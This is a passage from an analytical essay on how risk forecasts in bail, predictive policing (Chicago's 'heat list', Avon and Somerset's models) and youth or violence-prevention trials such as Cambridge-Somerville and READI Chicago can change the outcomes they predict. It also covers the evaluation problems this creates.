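The same thing can happen with bail. Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, half of them with a criminal record, and at first releases everyone. Within two years, police arrest 200 of the 500 with a record, 100 before their cases end and 100 after. They arrest 100 of the 500 without a record, 50 before their cases end and 50 after. A model trained on these results forecasts a 40% chance of arrest within two years for people with a record and 20% for everyone else.

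The court then detains everyone with a forecast above 30%. This prevents all 100 early arrests among people with a record. But many of these people lose their jobs, and after their release police arrest 250 of them within the two years.

| | Everyone released | People with a record detained |
|---|---|---|
| People arrested before their case ends | 150 | 50 |
| People arrested within two years | 300 | 350 |
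| AUC, judged when cases end | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| AUC, judged after two years | 0.62 | 0.66 |

When the cases end, the model will score worse than a coin toss, because the only people arrested are those it rated as safer. After two years its score will be higher than ever, even though its use has led to the arrest of 50 more people. If detention had instead cut the two-year figure for people with a record from 200 to 150, the AUC would have dropped to 0.57, and the court might have scrapped a policy that was working.

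van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that such cases make up a substantial share of the possibilities in a simple setting like this one, with two kinds of people and a past policy that treated everyone the same way. Real courts have never released everyone, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. The harm in the example is not extreme, though. Arrests among people with a record rise by a quarter, similar to the increase in new charges in Harris County. If detention had no net effect over two years, as the central estimate for Philadelphia and Miami-Dade roughly suggests, the two-year AUC would barely move.

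Another common check, calibration, tests whether about 40% of the people with a 40% forecast are arrested. Here it would reveal a change, since 50% are now arrested. But if the designers retrained the model on the new data, its forecast for people with a record would settle at 50%, much as Pavel's could settle at 95%. The paper also shows that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a court or hospital starts using it, it can't have been useful for decisions, because the outcomes haven't changed.

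Retraining can go wrong in the other direction if the model forecasts only arrests before trial. Suppose the court detains anyone whose forecast is above 15%. People with a record start at 20%, so the court holds them. None of them is arrested before trial, so the retrained model gives them 0% and the court releases them. The next version puts them back at 20%, and the court holds them again.

### Forecasts that name the decision

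Mishler and Dalmasso propose that a model should forecast what would happen under a stated decision, usually release, instead of what will happen. In the example, "40% if released" stays correct whether the court releases or detains these defendants, so the designers don't have to retrain the model whenever the court changes its policy. A second forecast, "50% if detained", would have shown the court, before it adopted its rule, that the predicted risk was higher under detention. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen proposed much the same for sentencing.

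These forecasts are reliable only if their assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is that the data include everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's later behaviour. This assumption fails for the burglary defendants, because housing affected both and nobody recorded it. The data must also include both released and held defendants of each kind. The court released nobody without a home, so the 60% would still be a guess even if the court had recorded housing.

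Each person's outcome must also depend only on the decision in his own case. That would be false if, for example, detaining one member of a gang led another to take over his drug sales. The people a court sees must stay much the same from year to year, and the forecast must affect them only through the decision. If police started following everyone with a high score, a forecast of "40% if released" would no longer be accurate.

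Mishler and Dalmasso assume that a detained defendant can't reoffend, but that holds only while he is detained, as it does for Ruben. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, 46% of the defendants whom courts initially detained were arrested again within two years. When a court compares "40% if released" with "0% if detained", the first figure covers two years and the second only a few weeks, so detention will always seem safer.

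Researchers can find some of the missing outcomes by comparing judges, because lenient judges release people whom strict judges would hold. But this does not work for the 36% of defendants whom every judge held at first, and courts are most confident about these defendants. To check the forecasts about them, a court would have to release some of them at random.

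## Listed by the police as likely to be in a shooting: Chicago

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a list of 426 people whom a statistical model, and the officers who reviewed its results, had identified as being at very high risk of gun violence. Unlike the defendants whose behaviour a bail judge forecasts, these people did not have to be under arrest, or even under suspicion, to be listed. The department called this the Strategic Subjects List, and officers nicknamed it the "heat list".

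*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is an evaluation of the pilot by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. It describes a very simple model that counted a person's links to people who had later died in homicides. A person had a first-degree link to a victim if the police had arrested the two together, and a second-degree link if the police had arrested each of them with the same third person. The count covered five years and gave recent links more weight. Each extra link raised the estimated risk by more than the one before. For some people the estimate was thousands of times higher than for the general public, which looked like a quirk of the formula, so the designers capped the scale at "500+".

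This first version estimated the chance that someone would kill the person on the list, not the chance that he would shoot anybody, and his own record of violence played no part in the score. The police described the people on the list more broadly, as likely to be a "party to violence", whether as shooter or victim. They had some reason to, because shooters and victims are often the same people at different times. But a man whose score is high because his friends are dead is not a future wrongdoer in any of the senses that applied to Ruben.

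Headquarters planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each of the 22 police districts, plus everyone who scored 500 or more. Its officers then changed the list using their own intelligence, and left off some people with very high scores. District commanders got the names without instructions. Researchers watched commanders give 48 presentations at management meetings, and nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of them. Most districts told officers to make contact with the people listed, either at home or when they saw them on the street. Only one district sent official visitors to warn people about their risk, and the visitors reached fewer than 5% of those on the list.

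### What changed for the people on the list

The department refused to choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues had to construct a comparison group. They started with 17,754 people who had an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. Their average risk score was only 30, compared with 269 for people on the list. The researchers estimated each person's probability of being on the list from their score, age, sex, race, arrest record and history of police contact, and gave more weight to people with higher probabilities. The weighted group closely resembled the listed people in most respects, but its average score was still lower, at 209, so the researchers adjusted for that separately. Because a small number of people received much of the weight, the group provided only about as much statistical information as 273 equally weighted people.

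The table compares the two groups over the following year. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Likelihood for listed people, relative to the matched group | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 times | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 times | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrest for a murder | 1.57 times | 0.64 to 3.89 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 times | 1.24 to 6.71 |

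The study found no sign that the list protected anyone, but its estimates are so uncertain that the list could have more than halved people's risk of getting shot or raised it by three-quarters. Homicides across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found falls at least as large when they pretended the list had come out in any of the six months before, so the fall was probably part of an existing trend.

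Three of the 426 people on the list died in homicides during the year. That is 0.7%, more than 200 times the rate among residents without a criminal record, so the model did identify people in unusual danger. But the list included only those three of the city's 405 homicide victims. Adding everyone recorded as the victim of a shooting or arrested for one brings the total to only 29, or about 7% of the list. An officer who hears "500 times the normal risk" could easily assume that the probability is much higher.

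### More shootings, or more arrests

The only clear difference between the groups was in arrests for shootings. Police arrested only nine people on the list for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group. The researchers also tested five outcomes, including a combined measure of any gun involvement, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance. After a strict correction for this, the difference would narrowly miss the usual standard of statistical significance.

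If the difference is real, it could have several causes. Suppose people in the matched group committed 20 shootings and the police solved a quarter of them. Each of the other rows in this invented example has nine arrests.

| | Shootings committed | Arrests of the real shooter | Arrests of the wrong person | Total arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched group | 20 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Being on the list led to more shootings | 36 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
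| The list helped police solve shootings | 20 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| The list led police to the wrong people | 20 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Only the second row describes a forecast that changed conduct. In the last two rows, only the arrests change, as with the thief whom the police followed.

Saunders and colleagues favour the explanation that officers used the list for leads. The police department told them that after a shooting, officers looked at people on the list as possible suspects. People on the list were about 50% more likely than the matched group to have at least one recorded stop or street contact, but this extra contact explained almost none of the extra arrests for shootings. So officers probably weren't finding shooters by stopping listed people more often, which fits the department's account fairly well. However, Chicago magazine reported that the police superintendent, Eddie Johnson, had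 said shortly before the evaluation became public that the list was not used to target people for arrest.

The evidence against a rise in shootings is weaker. The researchers tried to check whether the shootings came before or after the list, but they had dates for only five of the nine. One of those five happened before the list existed, so the list can't have caused that shooting, though it could still have led to the arrest. The researchers also argue that commanders, who were usually frank about problems, did not mention any surge in violence. But four extra shootings in a year would be easy to miss in a city with 405 homicides. The researchers rightly add that they cannot rule out the possibility that the list increased shootings.

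Another possible explanation is that officers at headquarters were good at predicting who would commit a shooting. They had used their own intelligence to decide who stayed on the list. If they knew that a man was carrying a gun, he was more likely both to be on the list and to commit a shooting, and the researchers could not match people on knowledge that wasn't in the data. If this explanation is right, the list neither caused the shootings nor helped to solve them.

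Arrest records alone can't settle this. Upturn, a group that studies technology and justice, suggested also using surveys of victims and records of treatment for gunshot wounds. Hospital records would help show whether violence rose or fell, because they include shootings for which the police have no suspect, but they would not usually identify the shooter.

Court records could show whether the extra arrests led to convictions. Jiao (2020), in *Patrolling the Future*, an undergraduate thesis at Duke University, used them to compare people living just inside the district that had the official visits with people living just outside it. Those inside were about twice as likely to be arrested again and then acquitted of every charge. Jiao concludes that the list led police to arrest more innocent people, but the evidence is weak. The police had not released the names, so Jiao treated everyone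 with a recent arrest for drugs, weapons or violence as if they were on the list. These people were about 40 on average, while those on the real list were about 23. More than 3,400 of them lived inside the district within half a mile of its boundary, so the estimated increase of 8.7 percentage points would mean about 300 extra people with acquittals. The official visitors had reached about 20 people, so most of the gap must have been caused by something else, such as different policing in the two areas.

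### What the police replied

The Chicago Police Department's *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016), a press release, called the findings outdated. The department was by then using Version 5 of the model, which it described as more than three times as accurate as the first. Version 5 relied less on a person's associates and more on his own recent history, such as how often someone had shot or attacked him and how often the police had arrested him for violence or weapons. The department also correctly pointed out that the researchers had not tested the model's accuracy. It had less reason to treat the study as a test of its home visits, since so few people on the list had received one.

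Saunders and colleagues cite the model's developers, who said in 2015 that 29% of the 400 highest scorers had become involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much better than 7% in a year, even allowing for the longer period. But the figure still combines victims with offenders, and it comes from checking an outcome forecast while the police were acting on the list. If four of the nine arrests in the pilot happened only because of the list, a similar check of the first version would have counted up to four successes that the list itself had produced. In version 5, an arrest caused by the list could also raise a person's next score if it was for violence, much as in the retraining of bail models.

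The reply didn't mention how many people had scores or who could see them. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), everyone with an arrest in the previous four years got a score, and by July 2018 almost 400,000 people had one. A driver arrested for speeding could have a score, but a gunshot victim who had never been arrested could not, even though the system was meant partly to protect victims. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and prosecutors sometimes received them.

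Many officers also misunderstood what a score meant. About 16% of the people with a Version 5 score were confirmed gang members, but one commander put the share of gang members and associates at about 95%, and an intelligence officer thought it was everybody. Some people with high scores received an official warning, and prosecutors could then charge them more harshly after a later arrest. Someone could therefore face a heavier charge partly because of a forecast that he might get shot, though this wasn't quite prepunishment, since it required a new arrest.

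### Robert McDaniel

The home visits began in July 2013 in Austin, a West Side neighbourhood with a great deal of gun violence. Those visited included Robert McDaniel, who was 22. *Chicago Police Using 'Heat List' to Prevent Violence* (2013), a *Chicago Tribune* story from the following month, reports that he had one misdemeanour conviction and several arrests for minor offences. He was probably on the list because of a childhood friend who had once been arrested with him over marijuana and had been shot dead the year before.

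The district commander told McDaniel he could meet the same fate and warned him not to commit more crimes. A criminal justice expert who came with her offered him help, such as job training. McDaniel told the newspaper he was thinking of accepting. He also said that his neighbours had noticed the police and that he was afraid they would take him for an informer.

The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) gives McDaniel's account of what happened next. Officers kept visiting the shop where he worked, and one day found a little marijuana in its safe and charged him with possession. Friends stopped talking to him. He agreed to appear in a German documentary to clear his name, but the film crew made his neighbours more suspicious. Some men he knew asked him whether he was a snitch. A day or two later, a man in a passing car shot him in the knee. McDaniel says someone connected to the shooter told him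 in hospital that a lot of people didn't believe his story. In August 2020, two gunmen ambushed him in an alley near his home, and he survived again. McDaniel believes the list caused the violence it had predicted.

Other evidence supports parts of McDaniel's account. Within weeks of the police visit, the newspaper reported it and his fear of what the neighbours would think, so he did not invent that fear after the shootings. A surveillance video shows the 2020 attack. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, because McDaniel didn't remember the date and the department releases such reports only for a specific date and place, but his uncle vouched for him and he has scars. The claimed motive for both shootings rests on McDaniel's word. He says he knows who carried out the second one but won't tell the police, because he refuses to become the informer that people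 think he is.

His explanation is plausible, but he was also in danger before anyone visited him. The evaluation's figures suggest that people on the original list had roughly a 5% chance of getting shot each year. At that rate, their chance of getting shot at least once over seven years would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%, and more than 120 of the 426 would have been shot by 2020 even if the list had never existed. The shootings of McDaniel are therefore not surprising enough to show that the list was to blame. The better evidence is the order of events and what he says he heard in hospital.

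The same newspaper story describes another man on the list, Jacobi Herring, who was shot dead in August 2013 as he walked home from a party. He lived in South Chicago, where the visits had not begun, so a visit can't have led his neighbours to suspect him. Herring had survived a shooting in 2008, and four people once arrested with him were also on the list. His death suggests that the forecast could come true without the police helping to cause it.

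If McDaniel is right about the motive, the forecast led to harm because people could see the police acting on it. Neighbours who never saw his score saw officers come to his door and leave without arresting him, and then saw a film crew. A letter or a phone call might have conveyed the same warning and offer of help without making anyone suspicious. McDaniel partly chose the publicity, although he sought it because of the visit.

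The evaluation could not have detected an effect like this. It followed people only until March 2014, probably before the first shooting, and very few of them had received a visit. If visits had raised the yearly risk for 20 people from 5% to 10%, there would have been about one extra victim in a year among the 426.

McDaniel's case therefore shows how a warning could expose someone to violence, but not how often that happens or whether the visits did more harm than good. Neither report accuses him of shooting anyone, so his is also not a case of a person driven to do wrong. The marijuana charge comes closest to fulfilling a prediction of crime, but it probably reflects closer surveillance more than a change in his behavior.

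The police did seem to lose McDaniel's cooperation because of the visits. In 2013 he was considering the offer of help. Years later, The Verge reunited him with Charles Perry, a community worker who had been one of the original visitors. Perry again offered to help him find work or training, but McDaniel refused, saying he couldn't trust the people involved.

### How the list ended

Chicago stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019, a month after the federal grant that paid for them ran out. The police department had made no plan to continue without the grant, and it did not have its own copy of the model, which belonged to a team at the Illinois Institute of Technology. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores were not updated between August 2016 and January 2019, and that nobody had evaluated Versions 2 to 5. KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun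 offenders, victims* reports that researchers thought the programme might identify people at higher risk of becoming victims, but that the scores soon went out of date and took a lot of work to maintain.

Jiao notes that neither the city nor the police gave a concrete reason for the decision. According to The Verge, the list was no longer worth the bad publicity. The lack of money and the poor state of the scores would also have been reason enough. Nothing suggests that the police stopped because they concluded the forecasts were changing people's behaviour.

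### Scoring people in Bristol

Some British police forces still score individuals. Wilding and Burgess, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*, a June 2026 investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, describe at least 23 models that Avon and Somerset Police built. Some forecast who would commit burglary or miss a court date, and others who would go missing or suffer domestic abuse. An app for managing offenders was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people.

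The force's own audit data from July 2025 suggest that the model in this app identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and that one in four of the people it flags do not offend. If 900 people in the area were going to offend, the model would flag 300 of them and miss 600, and it would also flag 100 people who would not offend. Its warnings are correct much more often than psychiatrists' predictions of violence were in the 1970s, partly because offending of any kind is far more common than serious violence. But as in Chicago, police attention to the people flagged may have affected both of the audit's figures.

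A burglary model did far worse. For more than three years, fewer than one in ten of the people it flagged went on to offend, according to the audit firm Eticas, which analysed the data for the investigation. The force replied that it had never put this model into use and that the audits had continued automatically. If so, nobody acted on the forecasts, and the police can't explain the false alarms by saying they prevented the burglaries. Their only remaining defence would be that some of the people flagged committed burglaries that nobody traced to them.

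Two other models scored children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation. They used records from the police, the council and other agencies, including school absences and free school meals. Later the police stopped using the council's data, and social workers noticed that the results got worse. One social worker complained that recent victims of sexual offences were scoring lower than people who had committed burglaries. The council had stopped using both models by June 2023, after staff called them unfit for operational use.

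Nobody can now work out what effect these scores had. Independent reviewers in 2023 could not find the models' source code, and neither the council nor the police seems to have recorded why they dropped the models. Gary Davies, who ran the project for the council, says his staff never relied on the scores. But The Bristol Cable (2026) reports that social workers used the programs to decide which children to help first, that police used them to look for potential abusers, and that safeguarding staff in schools could see the scores. If a low score led someone to delay helping a child who was then exploited, the forecast helped cause the harm it had rated unlikely. This is the reverse of the harm McDaniel describes.

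Few people in Bristol knew that they had a score, so they couldn't react to it, as Anderton did to his card, or challenge it. John Pegram, who runs a local police accountability group, was convicted of assault for striking an officer at a protest in 2017, though the officer conceded that it seemed to be an accident. In early 2024 he asked the police whether he was in the offender app, and they confirmed it only after he had hired solicitors. In 2025 they told him he had no risk score, because nothing had linked him to an offence in the previous two years. His lawyers have told the force that he intends to bring a legal challenge.

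### Homicide research and the European ban

The British government has also studied whether it can predict who will kill. In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study first called the Homicide Prediction Project and later "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment". The ministry said the study was only for research and used existing records of convicted offenders to learn more about the risk that people on probation would commit serious violence. Statewatch said the data also covered people with no convictions, which officials denied.

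Research like this can avoid the problem in the Chicago evaluation. If analysts use old records and no probation officer sees the results, the forecasts can't affect anyone's behaviour, so they can be compared fairly with what people did. That would no longer be true once officers began using the scores. Homicide is also so rare, even among people on probation, that most of those flagged would probably never kill anyone.

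The European Union has banned some forecasts of this kind since February 2025. Under its AI Act, nobody may use an AI system to predict the risk that a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality traits. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's preamble bases the ban on the presumption of innocence and says that authorities should judge people on what they have done. It lists nationality, debt and type of car among the facts that should not be enough for such a judgment.

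The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The Act also allows predictions of offending that don't rest solely on profiling, and predictions that someone will become a victim. It generally classes such systems as "high-risk" when the police use them, and sets extra requirements, such as human oversight. The ban does not apply to police forces in Britain, which has left the EU.

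Chicago's lists would be hard to classify under these rules. Version 5 used a person's own arrests for violence, and lawyers could argue over whether an arrest without a conviction is an objective fact about a crime. The first version would probably have fallen outside the ban, because on paper it predicted only who would be killed, even though officers later used it to look for suspects.

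## Offered help because of a forecast: Cambridge-Somerville and READI Chicago

The Chicago police refused to pick names for their list at random, so the evaluators had to estimate what the listed people would have done if they had not been listed. The organisers of two other programmes looked for people who seemed headed for trouble and offered help to some of them at random, hoping the help would prove the forecasts wrong.

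Berleman (1980), in *Juvenile Delinquency Prevention Experiments*, explains that such a programme needs an untreated control group to show how similar people behave without help. The people who give or receive help can say whether they liked it, but not what would have happened without it. Comparing a child's behaviour before and after the programme doesn't show this either, since some children get better or worse as they grow up for no obvious reason.

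Suppose a forecaster gives each of 200 boys a 40% chance of offending, and a coin toss decides which 100 get help. These are some possible results:

| Untreated boys who offend | Helped boys who offend | Baseline forecast of 40% | Effect of the help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | Right | About 15 fewer offenders |
| 25 | 25 | Too high | None |
| 40 | 40 | Right | None |
| 25 | 40 | Too high | About 15 more offenders |

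Someone who saw only the helped boys couldn't tell the first two rows apart, because 25 boys offend in both. The last two rows would also look the same. In the last row, a forecast that was wrong about the boys would seem perfectly accurate because the help had done harm.

The comparison measures only the effect of offering help because of a forecast, though, not the effect of the forecast itself, because the untreated boys have forecasts too. If teachers who know the forecasts treat every boy with a bad one as a thief, both groups suffer equally and the difference between them doesn't include that harm.

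### Boys in pairs

Richard Clarke Cabot, a physician and professor at Harvard, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts in 1935. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) reports that he was appalled by a study of men from the state's reformatory, 80% of whom had reoffended. He wanted to reach boys before they got into trouble with the law. The staff looked for boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas who played truant, stole small things or, in kindergarten, threw tantrums. Schools supplied most of the names, and welfare agencies, churches and the police supplied others. The staff also included a similar number of boys whom teachers considered average, so that taking part would not mark a boy as a future criminal.

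A psychiatrist and two social workers then forecast each boy's future from a thick case file. *A Validation of the Glueck Social Prediction Scale for Proneness to Delinquency* (Thompson, 1953) describes their scale, which ran from −5 for the boys most likely to become delinquent to +5 for those least likely to. They rated the boys separately, without a formula, and if they disagreed, they discussed the case until at least two of them agreed. The reasons they noted most often were the boy's home, neighbourhood and intelligence.

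Psychologists sorted 650 boys into 325 pairs, matching them on 142 characteristics that included health, aggressiveness, the father's job and the delinquency forecast. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got help, with some exceptions, mainly because the staff kept brothers in the same group. The study was the first randomised experiment in criminology.

A counsellor visited each boy in the treatment group about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. Counsellors took the boys on trips, tutored them, encouraged them to go to church and advised their parents. Over a hundred boys received medical or psychiatric attention. The control group got no special services. In 1942 the staff had to cut the study to 253 pairs because of wartime shortages, and the programme ended in 1945.

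### What became of the forecasts

Thompson checked the ratings of 100 of these boys against what they had done by the age of 17. Only 20 had become delinquent. One committee member had rated 49 of the boys minus, and 18 of those (37%) became delinquent, compared with two of the 46 (4%) rated plus. This member's ratings therefore separated boys at higher risk from boys at lower risk. But if the help had not changed them, the other 31 boys rated minus were false positives. The other two members predicted about equally well.

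Each member was right about 62% to 65% of the boys, whereas predicting that no boy would become delinquent would have been right about 80% of them. As with the Baxstrom patients, these percentages weight both kinds of mistake equally. Cabot had more reason than a hospital to tolerate false positives, because a boy who would never have stolen anything loses little by getting a tutor and some trips, provided the help is harmless.

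About half of these boys had received help, and Thompson doesn't give the committee's results separately for the untreated ones. So we can't tell from the figures how accurately the ratings predicted what would happen without help. Thompson does give separate results for a rival method, a scale that the Harvard criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck had published in 1950. It used five facts about a boy's family: the father's discipline, the mother's supervision, each parent's affection and how closely the family held together. Eleanor Glueck scored the 100 boys from their old files, without knowing how they had turned out.

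| Glueck forecast | Untreated boys who became delinquent | Treated boys who became delinquent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely to become delinquent | 11 of 14 (79%) | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Unlikely to become delinquent | 1 of 38 (3%) | 1 of 37 (3%) |

The results for the untreated boys test the baseline forecast, which did very well. The gap between the two groups in the top row is an estimate of the effect of the help. Thompson suggested that counsellors might have saved the four treated boys who had a bad score but stayed out of trouble. That is possible, but three untreated boys with bad scores did too. With so few boys, the gap could easily be due to chance. Thompson had also picked boys with unusually complete files, who may not have been typical.

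The larger comparisons showed no benefit. Of the 325 boys assigned to receive help, 96 had appeared in court by 1948, compared with 92 of the 325 controls. By 1956, courts had convicted 107 of the remaining 253 treated boys of a serious crime, and 95 of their 253 matched controls. Neither difference was statistically significant. Berleman reviewed ten experiments in preventing delinquency, and the final reports of nine concluded that the help was ineffective.

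### Thirty years later

Joan McCord, who had worked on the 1956 follow-up, began tracing the men again in 1975, when they were in their forties. Those who had received help tended to remember it as useful. But *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (McCord, 1978) reported that the treated group had done worse than the control group on measures of crime, death, disease, occupational status and job satisfaction.

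In *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program*, McCord (1981) then combined the most serious outcomes: conviction for a major crime, death before age 35, or a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these had happened to 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls. If we ignore the pairing and treat the groups as separate samples of 253 men each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 2 to 18 percentage points.

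The finding about crime alone is harder to interpret. Treated men were more likely to have committed two or more crimes, but only among men who had committed at least one. The coin toss made the treated and untreated groups similar overall, but it didn't guarantee that the offenders in each group would be similar. If counselling had kept some of the mildest offenders out of court, the remaining treated offenders would look worse on average even if counselling had harmed nobody. The combined measure avoids this problem because it covers everyone.

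The groups also weren't perfectly balanced at the start. Fathers were absent from 78 of the treated boys' homes and 58 of the controls'. Welsh and colleagues cite Gottfredson's observation that the controls were slightly better off on 19 of 20 background measures. These small differences may account for some of the ten points. McCord also looked at many outcomes, so some may have differed by chance.

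By 2018, researchers had established that most of the men were dead. In *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) found no significant difference in how long the two groups had lived. Eighteen treated men and 14 controls had died before age 40. Over their whole lives, the treated men's death rate was 18% higher, with a range from 2% lower to 41% higher. Welsh and colleagues concluded that the harm seen in middle age had not persisted, but their figures are also consistent with a modest harm that persisted. By 2022 the team had begun a similar follow-up of crime over the men's whole lives.

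There is fairly good evidence that five years of friendly help didn't reduce these boys' offending, and weaker evidence that it harmed them. If it did, forecasts that Cabot hoped to defeat became partly self-fulfilling.

### Raised expectations and summer camps

McCord's explanation in 1981 was that the counsellors had raised the boys' expectations of life without giving them the means to meet those expectations, and that the boys became disillusioned when the help stopped. This would explain why the treated men were less satisfied with their work, but the reason may simply be that they had less prestigious jobs.

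McCord later came to favour a different explanation, that the boys had been a bad influence on one another at summer camp. Psychologists call this process deviancy training: boys who brag about breaking rules win laughter and attention from other boys, and so learn to do it more. Cabot's staff had looked for boys likely to become delinquent, and at the camps these boys spent a lot of time together with little supervision. Much of the harm seemed to fall on treated boys who had been to the camps.

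The trouble is that counsellors chose who went to camp. They may have sent the boys who were already getting into trouble, and nobody made a similar choice among the controls. Suppose half of the treated boys went. Two quite different stories would then produce the same figures:

| | Extra bad outcomes among campers | Extra bad outcomes among the other treated boys |
|---|---|---|
| Camp adds 20 points to a boy's risk, and the rest of the programme adds nothing | 20 points | 0 points |
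| The whole programme adds 10 points for everyone, and counsellors sent boys who were 10 points riskier than their partners, leaving boys who were 10 points safer | 10 + 10 = 20 points | 10 − 10 = 0 points |

The way counsellors chose boys for the camps could therefore make the camps appear harmful when something else about the programme caused the harm. It couldn't create the overall gap of ten points, because any extra risk among the boys who went would be matched by lower risk among those who stayed behind. It is plausible that the camps caused the harm, but the trial didn't test this, because the staff didn't choose at random which boys in the programme went.

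### Whether the label did it

A third explanation, labelling theory, is closer to Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. It holds that treating people as deviant can make them more so. Teachers and employers turn away from someone they consider a delinquent, and he may come to see himself as one too. In 1951 the American sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished the rule-breaking that first gets a person into trouble from the later rule-breaking that results from other people's reactions to it.

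Labelling explains the Cambridge-Somerville results less well than it may seem to. The committee had rated the control boys too, and many of their teachers had called them difficult, so the ratings alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Only the treated boys had a counsellor visiting them at home. Neighbours could have noticed the visits, as Robert McDaniel's neighbours noticed the police, but about half the boys had joined the study as average boys, so a visit wasn't a reliable sign that anyone expected a boy to turn out badly.

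Juvenile courts provide a stronger test, because a court case gives a young person an official label. *Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) reviewed 29 controlled trials, involving 7,304 young people, that compared formal processing by the juvenile justice system with a lighter response, such as letting the young person go or sending them to a service outside the courts. Formal processing should reduce later offending if punishment and official warnings deter, and increase it if labels do harm.

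Petrosino and colleagues found no sign that processing reduced crime, and almost all the results pointed towards more offending. This was true of how many young people reoffended, how often and how seriously, and of the offences they reported themselves. The self-reports matter because closer police attention wouldn't lead a young person to admit to more offences in a survey.

These trials still don't show that the label caused the harm. A court case can also take a teenager out of school or bring him together with other offenders, and some of those who avoided court may have got help instead. The trials also differ from Cabot's programme, in which counsellors were mostly responding to what a boy might do rather than to an alleged offence, and their visits left no court record.

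The newer bail study from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade suggests a more concrete way a label can do harm. An employer who checks criminal records can reject an applicant whether or not the applicant sees himself as a criminal. This version of the theory fits formal convictions much better than it fits friendly visits from a counselor in 1940.

### Jobs for men at risk of gun violence

READI Chicago, short for Rapid Employment and Development Initiative, served adults in much greater danger. Bhatt, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence*, report a randomised trial with 2,456 men in the same city as the police list. The programme offered an 18-month job, other support and cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change the thoughts that lead them to act badly.

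An algorithm identified some of the men, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others, and some came by way of prison. According to Arnold Ventures' *Evaluation of the Rapid Employment and Development Initiative (READI) to Prevent Violence*, the programme was for men at high risk of committing gun violence, suffering it, or both. So, like the police list, it wasn't based only on a forecast of wrongdoing.

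The control group shows how accurately the forecast predicted being shot, but not how many of the men would have shot somebody else. Over 20 months, the group suffered 11 shootings or homicides per 100 men, or about 6.6 a year. That is somewhat higher than the rate on Chicago's first police list, where roughly 5% of people were shot in a year. The men were in extraordinary danger, although at least 89 of every 100 were not shot during the 20 months.

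Only 55% of the men who received an offer started the programme. The fair comparison is between everyone with an offer and everyone without one, because men who turn up for work on the first day may be less likely to shoot anyone in any case. To estimate the effect on the men who started, researchers can then divide the difference in outcomes by 0.55, much as they did with strict and lenient bail judges. For example, if 10% of the controls and 7.8% of the men with an offer were later arrested, the effect would be a reduction of 2.2 ÷ 0.55 = 4 percentage points, provided that the offer made no difference to men who never started.

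### What changed, and for whom

The trial's main outcome, an index combining three measures of serious violence, showed no statistically significant change after 20 months. Researchers name a main outcome in advance so that they can't later pick whichever result looks best, and by that standard the trial didn't show that READI worked.

Arrests for shootings and homicides, one of the three measures, fell by 65%. But after an adjustment for testing several outcomes, a result at least that strong would occur about 13% of the time even if the programme did nothing. Bhatt and colleagues also estimate that the programme saved society between $182,000 and $916,000 per participant, or between 4 and 18 times what it cost. This result is statistically significant, unlike the change in the index, because shootings are so expensive that the fall in them makes up most of the total. The estimated savings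 are therefore too high if that fall was partly due to chance.

The results were much stronger for the men whom outreach workers had referred. Among them, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79%, and they were victims of these crimes 43% less often. Both results remained significant after the adjustment. The researchers had planned to look at this group before they saw the results, which makes it less likely that the findings were due to chance.

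Arrests can fall because men commit fewer shootings or because the police have less reason to suspect them, and a man with a steady job may attract less suspicion. The evaluators of the police list couldn't tell these explanations apart. The fall in victims helps to do so, because whether a man is shot doesn't depend on whom the police suspect. Since shooters are often victims too, a fall in both arrests and victims suggests that the men's lives had become less violent.

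Outreach workers may have been good at judging who would use the help, which is a different skill from judging who is dangerous. Ruben's chance of another burglary is 30% if the authorities leave him alone and 15% if they help him. A second man's chance might be 50% either way. If only one job is available, a forecaster who ranks the men by risk will offer it to the second man, even though it would lower only Ruben's risk. To choose well, the programme needs two forecasts for each man, one with help and one without.

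Risk still matters, because help can't prevent much violence among men who wouldn't have been violent anyway. The declines were concentrated among outreach referrals with a higher predicted risk, and Bhatt and colleagues suggest that people and algorithms may choose participants better together than separately. That seems sensible, but the evidence comes from a subgroup within a subgroup, so the idea needs testing in another trial.

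The 20-month follow-up is also barely longer than the 18-month job. A man who is at work all day has less time to get into a fight, and this benefit could end when the job does. The Cambridge-Somerville study is a reason for caution because its worst results appeared only after three decades.

### When success looks like a mistake

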